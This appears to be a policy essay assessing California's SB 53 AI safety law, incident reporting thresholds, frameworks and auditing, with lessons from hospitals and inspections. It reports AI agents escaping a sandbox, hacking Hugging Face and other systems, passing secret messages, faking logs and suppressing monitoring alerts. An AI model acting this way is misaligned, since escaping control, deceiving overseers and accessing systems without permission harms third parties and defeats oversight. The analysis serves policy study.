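It is less clear whether Google followed its plan. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini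 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, and that people had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. This is plausible, but the order of the releases doesn't prove it. Some of the higher score could also come from longer reasoning, because the comparison is between a special mode and an ordinary model. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model without giving outsiders a way to check. California's duty to publish risk assessments also covers substantially modified models, so it could matter legally whether this update was "substantial".

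Anthropic kept its promise to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, but only after narrowing that standard. The company's voluntary policy still led to stronger protection than earlier Anthropic models had. Its legal commitments are weaker. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law, which Gallagher describes as much less substantial than the voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She is a critic, but Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive and chose to score it for that reason.

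If a binding duty gives companies a reason to promise less, one would expect them to publish thin documents. Gallagher concludes that the rest of the industry will follow if Anthropic treats the law this way, but one company's choice doesn't establish that.

She also reports an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account fits the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI said the model lacked the ability that would have made a safeguard necessary.

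### Which plans changed a decision?

| Case | Date | Did the developer keep its promise? | Did the plan change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes, after narrowing the standard | Probably; the release had stronger protections |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex: misuse | February 2026 | Yes | Probably; the High rating brought in new controls |
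| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex: misalignment | February 2026 | Disputed | No |
| Google, Deep Think | February 2026 | Disputed | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, Astra | August 2026 | Mostly | Yes, together with the break-in |

The evidence for the three positive cases comes largely from the companies' own statements. OpenAI and Anthropic might have protected their more dangerous models anyway, because a weapon or cyberattack traced to their products would be disastrous for them. Astra is the strongest case because OpenAI treated it differently from another of its models at the same time and made a visible sacrifice.

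The table has too few rows to compare the periods before and after January 2026, and the rows are not a fair sample, because watchdogs look for broken promises and companies publicise the ones they keep. A developer that quietly held back a model because of its framework might never appear in the table. The table also doesn't track any one company across the change in the law. xAI's breach was in 2025, while OpenAI's disputes and its best decision were in 2026.

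OpenAI delayed both the development and the release of Astra. This is an exception to Gallagher's argument, made before that decision, that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. But a legal duty was not enough to make OpenAI resolve its unclear rule before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, or to make Google publish new tests along with Deep Think. In each of these cases, the developer decided for itself whether its rule applied, and no independent body had the power to overrule it before release.

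## Did California's law make a difference to the 2026 AI hacking incidents?

California's law had been in force for just over six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The law did not prevent the attack, and state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The law may have prevented other incidents, but there is no public evidence either way.

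### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without asking a person before each action. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well such agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that it believed had no route to the open internet. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a stronger model that OpenAI had not released.

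The agents had a set of hacking problems to solve. They escaped the sandbox, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems to look for them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

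Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, published an investigation in late August. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigation, so the report is much better evidence about the agents than about the company. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

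Other incidents came to light over the following months. OpenAI's agents had tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and had got into an Australian government health database. An Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia's police a false report about an unsolved murder, and another Anthropic model had got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These examples appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI developers. Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems. Getting past a paywall is much less serious than entering a health database, but in both cases an agent gained access without permission.

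### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California requires a report only if an event fits one of four categories. Three of them clearly did not apply.

| Reportable event | What happened at Hugging Face | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results | No reported injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Damage far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
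| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents hid some of what they did; the increase in risk is open to dispute | Arguable |

The third row shows how much the injury requirement matters. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for days, and they attacked a company unconnected to the test. If the attack had physically injured even one person, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state.

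In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide the fourth category into three elements and doubt that the incident met all of them.

The first element is deceiving the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which became public a month later, make it harder to argue that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task.

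Second, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED read this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of this exclusion fits the text better. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking ability inside a sandbox, not to find out whether the agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident caused little financial damage and no injuries, so it fell far short of the mass harm described in the statute. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm somewhat, and the legislature is unlikely to have wanted a report on each one. However, this element concerns what the event showed about future risk, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk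 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, and hundreds of them worked together.

State officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings about the secret messages and the logs. Those findings strengthen the case for a report, but they don't settle the third element.

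A later disclosure may fit the fourth category better. In October OpenAI reported that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, although OpenAI could still dispute that risk had increased. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report about it.

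A mandatory report would have added very little in the Hugging Face case. The law requires little more than the date and a short summary, and allows 15 days. OpenAI published a fuller account five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, but that announcement had given OpenAI a strong reason to explain itself. A reporting duty matters more when the victim says nothing or doesn't know. Mission Local notes that Reuters later connected OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. The state's threshold did not cover that incident either.

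The Office of Emergency Services defends the threshold by saying that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair point, since reports of minor faults could easily overwhelm a state office. But the threshold could be lower without covering every incident. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a security failure. Most of these reports could be brief, and developers could send the details after dealing with the emergency.

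Their strongest argument is that, under the present definition, a developer must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen before it knows whether it has to report. Those questions are difficult, and the state would want a report so that it could investigate them. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same weakness despite their shorter 72-hour deadline.

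### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The duty to follow a framework covers events that the reporting duty does not, because a developer can break its own rules without anybody being hurt. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of danger legislators had in mind when they required frameworks to cover internal deployment.

Whether OpenAI broke a rule depends partly on what counts as deployment. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company deploys a High-rated model internally on a large scale. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, and more than a thousand agents is a large number by most standards. OpenAI could reply that it was testing the models, not deploying them, and that a test of dangerous abilities has to remove some protections. This reply is reasonable for the filters but less convincing for the monitoring, because a researcher can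 watch a model closely without making the test less accurate.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That defence would be much weaker for the models in the July attack. According to the state, their agents kept up a coordinated attack for about two and a half days without human direction, which is close to what most people would call long-range autonomy.

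OpenAI's admission that it was not monitoring the unreleased model is good evidence of a safety failure, but it does not prove that the company broke the law. The law requires OpenAI to keep the promises in its separate compliance document. If the promises about internal testing are vague, OpenAI may have taken a serious risk without breaking them.

No independent body has decided the question. METR and Redwood had agreed not to look into the company's safeguards, and California has announced no finding about the framework. At the August hearing, seven months into the law's first year, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

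### What is California suing OpenAI for?

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. He is the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, but he sued under older and more general laws. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets the state sue over a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

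The Unfair Competition Law could have brought SB 53 into the case indirectly, because a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice. Vinyas (2026) lists the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and a breach of SB 53 is not among them. The unlawful practice listed is the public nuisance. The fraud claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safety and the stolen and false credentials its agents used to enter other systems. The unfairness claim is that OpenAI developed powerful models without safeguards to match the danger.

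The introduction to Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The passage does not name the Preparedness Framework. It supports the argument that OpenAI misled people when it promised careful monitoring and secure testing. A published framework could be useful evidence for this, since it records what the company said it would do, but the state could have used a voluntary framework in the same way.

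The older laws may be preferable because SB 53 contains no general duty to test models safely. A public nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing was itself dangerous, whatever OpenAI had written about it.

The possible remedies are also broader. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made through them. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently, for example by counting each misleading statement. But for a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its practices would probably matter more than the fine.

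Bonta's complaint includes a figure that his office got from OpenAI: during testing, the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the number is still the most informative statistic about loss of control at any developer. The state obtained it while investigating OpenAI, not through SB 53's incident reports.

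Bonta says he should have received much more. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that since July it has, among other steps, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

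OpenAI's other main reply is that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support this, as does METR's testimony to Congress. METR said that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a widespread problem is a better reason to sue other developers as well than to excuse OpenAI, because it can be just as dangerous to the people whose computers the agents attack.

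### Would the vetoed bill have worked better?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident and that critics who had called its concerns science fiction had been wrong. He could consistently think that SB 53 was the best law Newsom would sign and that SB 1047 would have done more.

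SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Nathan Calvin of Encode believes those audits and a duty to take extra precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years. Newsom's office rejects the criticism. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said he had signed SB 53 to address frontier AI and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

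The shutdown requirement would probably not have helped much at Hugging Face, because OpenAI says it didn't know the attack was happening. Audits are more promising, because an auditor might have noticed before July that nobody was watching some of the most capable models. But the auditor would have had to examine the testing environment as well as the company's procedures. The California official who checked PG&E's pipeline programme before the San Bruno explosion had the same opportunity and missed the fault.

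U.S. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna both said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI has an interest in looking responsible, so the details of any bill it supports will be better evidence of its views than this general statement.

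Newsom's defence depends on the law being updated. Bauer-Kahan said in August that when the law passed in 2025, no developer's models had met the thresholds for an incident report. Legislators had therefore written the reporting duty for more dangerous models than existed at the time. Less than a year later, AI agents were attacking other companies, and the law's definition of a reportable incident still excluded those attacks.

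### Has the law produced useful evidence?

A law like SB 53 could be worthwhile even if it didn't prevent incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for governments: regulating a fast-changing technology too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a partial solution because the law is supposed to generate evidence that later policies can use. Developers design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and the government checks what they say.

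Several of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser at OpenAI. They have relevant expertise but are not impartial judges of how well the approach works.

By this standard the law's first year was disappointing. Most of the important public evidence about the hacking incidents reached people in other ways:

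| What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | The victim announced it |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily |
| Hundreds of agents cooperated and some logs were false | Outside researchers investigated with OpenAI's permission |
| Agents had hijacked a German website in May | Journalists reported it |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI told the attorney general's office, which published the number in its lawsuit |

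SB 53 produced some evidence by making developers publish frameworks and test summaries that outsiders could examine, although the largest companies were already publishing much of this. The legal duty also gave OpenAI's critics a stronger reason to pursue their complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and that dispute exposed an unclear rule.

The law may also have produced evidence that the public can't see, because large developers send confidential summaries of internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI's summaries could be among the most valuable documents the law has generated if they described weak monitoring before July, though it would also be useful to know if they described everything as under control. But the summaries can help later policy only if someone with the expertise to understand them shares what they learn. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting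 how officials can share information from such assessments. They argue that this information is much less useful if it stays inside a state agency, especially when it concerns national security.

The "verify" half of Carnegie's description has been weaker than the "trust" half. OpenAI decided which dates the outside researchers could study and which questions they would not examine. The attorney general had legal powers to demand information but says he still didn't get it. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

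The law's failure to cover the attack gave legislators a real case to compare with their definition and prompted a public hearing within a month. This provides some evidence for later policy, but only after a real attack. Legislators could have found the same gap by working through a hypothetical attack before they passed the bill.

### Why can't one year settle the question?

Suppose researchers compare serious AI hacking incidents in the years before California's law took effect with those in an equal number of years afterwards. If the law made no difference and nothing else changed, any given incident would be equally likely to fall in either period. If the law halved the rate, an incident would have a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period. The researchers would have to work out from the incidents whether that chance was one in two or one in three.

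Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To meet both standards here, they would need about 68 incidents, 45 before the law and 23 after it. With fewer incidents, even a large change can be a coincidence. Chance alone would produce a change at least as large as a fall from 20 to 10 about one time in ten.

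OpenAI's 80 losses of control are not enough to show whether the law made a difference, because there is no public count for an equal period before it. The 80 are also unlikely to be independent. Seven hundred agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but that should not count as 700 separate pieces of evidence about SB 53. If incidents typically came in groups of four with a single cause, such as one badly secured testing environment, researchers would need about 270 incidents instead of 68.

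The raw totals are also misleading because the industry is growing. If a developer loses control of its agents 80 times in one year and 120 times in the next, but runs three times as many agents in the second year, the total rises by half while the rate per agent falls by half. A stronger model may also escape from a sandbox that would have held its predecessor, so the number of escapes could rise even if the developer's precautions were improving.

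Better reporting can also make a safer industry look worse. Suppose developers have 200 incidents in a year but notice only a quarter of them, so they record 50. The next year they monitor their agents more closely, and they have 120 incidents but notice three-quarters of them, so they record 90. Recorded incidents have risen by 80 per cent even though actual incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. Something similar may have happened in 2026. The advocacy groups' lawsuit describes companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of possible incidents after July. Part of that increase must have come from companies searching old records for events they had missed. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED rightly warned that the other developers' silence did not prove they had had none.

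Even an accurate count would not isolate the law's effect. Researchers could compare American states that had planning laws for toxic chemicals with states that didn't, because each state had its own factories. The largest AI developers sell the same models everywhere, so California's law could change what they do in Texas as much as in California. Smaller developers, which are exempt from the framework duty, make a poor comparison group because they have less money, fewer agents and usually weaker models. The attack also led OpenAI to tighten its monitoring and later pause some work on Astra, so any improvement after July could be a response to the break-in, the lawsuits or the bad publicity.

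Catastrophes are too rare for us to learn much about the law's effect by counting them. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and the law halves it, ten years without a catastrophe become only about 1.05 times as likely. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the law had halved the risk should be about 51 per cent confident after ten such years.

Smaller measurements could be more informative in the meantime. One is how long a developer takes to notice that it has lost control of an agent, and whether its staff notice before anyone else does. In the Hugging Face case, the victim found out days before OpenAI did. Developers could record this delay for every incident, including harmless ones. If it fell steadily over the next year or two, that would be good evidence that their monitoring had improved, even if better monitoring also increased the number of known incidents.

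## What makes a required plan change what an organisation does?

Legislators who want to improve an AI planning law won't have a useful count of incidents for years. They can still learn from hospitals, factories and other workplaces, where researchers have tested separate parts of a mandate, such as compulsion, inspection and how companies pay their auditors.

### Surgical checklists, chosen and imposed

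The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including checks that the team has the right patient and the right part of the body. The operating team confirms the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) report that the death rate fell by almost half at the eight hospitals around the world that piloted the checklist.

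From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

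| | Eight pilot hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Support | A local leader, management backing, training and a visit from the researchers | Some kind of education programme at 97 hospitals; no compulsory team training |
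| Evidence of use | Researchers recorded six precautions for each patient | Hospitals reported their own compliance, at least 98% after June 2010 |

Ontario's checklists may have saved some lives. The odds of death fell by an estimated 9 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months after adoption. But the range excludes a benefit close to the one at the pilot hospitals.

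One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. In an editorial reported in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted that Ontario's compliance was as high as the hospitals claimed. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after checklists became compulsory, teams fully completed them for only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply only among those patients. Part of the difference must be a selection effect, since a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form.

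The pilot study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who knew that researchers were studying them may have taken more care. But Haynes and colleagues did find that the teams changed what they did. The share of patients who received all six precautions rose from 34 to 57 per cent. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Ontario is rich too, so it probably had less to gain.

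Urbach and colleagues found no sign that Ontario hospitals that adopted the checklist early did better than those that waited until the reporting deadline was near. This suggests that willingness didn't make the difference, but the test is weak because more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month and an early start is only a rough sign of enthusiasm. The evidence doesn't show that compulsion made the checklist less effective. More likely, the true benefit was smaller than the pilot suggested and Ontario didn't do enough to make teams use the checklist properly.

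A ministry that looked only at the province's figures would have had little chance of finding this out, because reported compliance was nearly perfect. California could make the same mistake if it treated an AI developer's statement that it follows its framework as evidence of safety.

### Security spending in hospitals

Data breaches at American hospitals are closer to the AI case, because hospitals must defend against attackers who adapt. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared hospitals' security spending before any breach with their spending in response to one. The study followed 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013). Spending in advance was associated with fewer breaches, while spending afterwards made no clear difference.

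Legal pressure weakened the benefit of spending in advance. In a version of the analysis based on estimated costs, each extra unit of such spending went with a breach rate about 4 per cent lower where no law applied, but only about 1 per cent lower where one did. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a seminar summary of the study, suggests that this may be because hospitals under a legal duty buy whatever satisfies the rule, while those acting voluntarily have to work out where they are vulnerable.

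The same table also contains evidence in favour of security requirements. Among hospitals with no measured security spending, those under a law had an estimated breach rate about 79 per cent lower than those without one. Perhaps the law raised the minimum standard, which left less for extra spending to achieve. If so, a smaller return on voluntary effort would be a sign that the law was working.

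Both estimates are uncertain. The 95 per cent range for the difference between 4 and 1 per cent, calculated from the published standard error, just includes zero. States with laws may also have differed in other ways. The hospitals that spent early may have had better managers, and although Kwon and Johnson used a statistical correction for this, such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

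Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, looked for symbolic compliance more directly, using data on over 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Their model sorted hospitals into two groups by how the likelihood of a breach changed over time, and they interpreted one group as symbolic adopters, meaning hospitals that had adopted their computer systems and procedures for show. Security spending reduced breaches only in the other group, and the benefit took time to appear. The "symbolic" label is an interpretation, because the researchers could not observe which hospitals had adopted for show and the model used the breaches themselves to form the groups.

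Like the evidence from construction, this research suggests that a mandate has the most effect where good practice is missing. A developer that had never tested its models for hacking ability would have more to gain from a mandate than Anthropic or OpenAI, provided somebody checked that it ran the tests.

### Random inspections

Inspectors tend to go where something has gone wrong, so most studies of inspections have trouble separating the effect of the visit from the reason for it. But California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

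Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. This is stronger evidence than RAND's finding that injuries fell after inspectors cited specific failures, because random selection largely rules out regression to the mean. But the inspectors looked at machines and working conditions as well as written programmes, so the result supports inspection in general and provides little evidence about plans.

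Inspection may also make organisations take a practice more seriously. Angst and colleagues cite Levin (2006), who found that American hospitals facing active inspection by an accreditation body were more likely to put quality-management programmes into practice.

SB 53 did not give California an AI inspectorate like Cal/OSHA. An inspector could be useful without settling any difficult scientific question. For example, OpenAI was not monitoring one of its most capable models during the July hacking tests. An inspector who asked for the monitoring records of every test then running might have discovered this in an afternoon. There are too few AI developers to repeat the Levine study on them, but the threat of an unannounced visit could still affect how they behave.

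### Who pays the auditor?

Illinois will use private auditors instead of state inspectors, and developers will hire the auditors. The full audit reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the National Law Review.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who hires the auditor. Regulators there already required polluting factories to have yearly audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial with 473 factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

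- they assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The new system also led the factories to cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations (roughly a fifth of the typical variation in the readings). Most of the changes to auditing were introduced together, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

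California passed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or carry out audits of AI companies' compliance with state law. They may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must report any important gaps in the evidence available to them and keep their records for ten years. Legislators removed a rule from an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit.

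SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The title will mean that the state recognises the auditor's expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire such an organisation, and the bill's sponsor calls this a "voluntary flexible framework" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

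| | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have an audit? | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Only if another law requires one | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | The developer | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The company may pay "reasonable compensation" | The company, at market rates; the fee can't depend on the result |
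| What checks the auditor? | Repeat measurements | The state receives the full report | The state can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register | The state can suspend or withdraw the title |

A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed still has a reason to please the client. Illinois could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from developers, without changing what the auditors examine.

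The Gujarat reforms also depended on a second measurement, which a technician could take by putting another probe in the chimney. This is harder to arrange for AI because no instrument measures how well a company manages risk. But a second team could repeat some parts of an AI audit. If an auditor reports that a model failed to break into a test network, the team could run the same test on the same model. It could also pick 50 monitoring alerts at random and find out what staff did about each one.

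### Should the government write part of the plan?

Neither the state laws nor the EU Code sets the level of safety a plan must reach. They differ more in what a regulator can do about a poor plan. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. A state attorney general has to show that a developer broke a specific duty, and a developer that sets a weak threshold may not have broken one.

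The Commission has been able to use these powers on general-purpose models for only four months, which is too little time to judge whether the powers make developers write stricter frameworks or follow them more closely.

California considered going further than the EU. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August, about two weeks before the governor signed the bill, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill. The first version had instead offered developers legal protection for certified models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers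 would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but as strong a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

Ontario's experience suggests that good content is not enough. Most of its hospitals used a standard checklist written by experts, and the results varied little with the version they chose. But requiring minimum content gives inspectors something definite to enforce. Cal/OSHA's inspectors could cite an employer for failing to train its workers because the regulation required every employer's programme to include training.

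A minimum standard can also stop helping once everyone has met it. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that certified that they had met the first stage of a federal standard for electronic records. At first, these hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders than similar hospitals, but they did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. The early gain is a good reason to set a standard, but attackers keep improving after a hospital has met it, just as AI models do after a developer has passed an audit.

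Requiring an official to approve the whole plan would be more demanding than setting a few minimum rules. But approval helps only if the official examines the plan carefully, as BP's approved plan for the Gulf of Mexico showed. An undeserved approval may do harm, because a company can cite it when people question its safety. For AI, it makes more sense to start by requiring specific precautions that an inspector can verify, such as continuous monitoring of models during dangerous tests.

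### OpenAI's request

OpenAI asked California for a rule of this kind on 21 August 2026. It wanted legislators to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor frontier models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security.

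The first part describes the attack on Hugging Face very closely, and would have required OpenAI to do the monitoring it failed to do in July. But unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another such attack and still have no duty to report it to the state.

Critics had several reasons to distrust the request. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Eighteen days before OpenAI made its request, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. The legislative session was almost over, so there was little time to pass anything. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them.

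The commercial criticism is more important because it concerns the rule's effect as well as OpenAI's sincerity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra duties could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had already started paying for stricter monitoring of its own models that month, so a legal duty would have added less to its costs than to the costs of a rival that had not.

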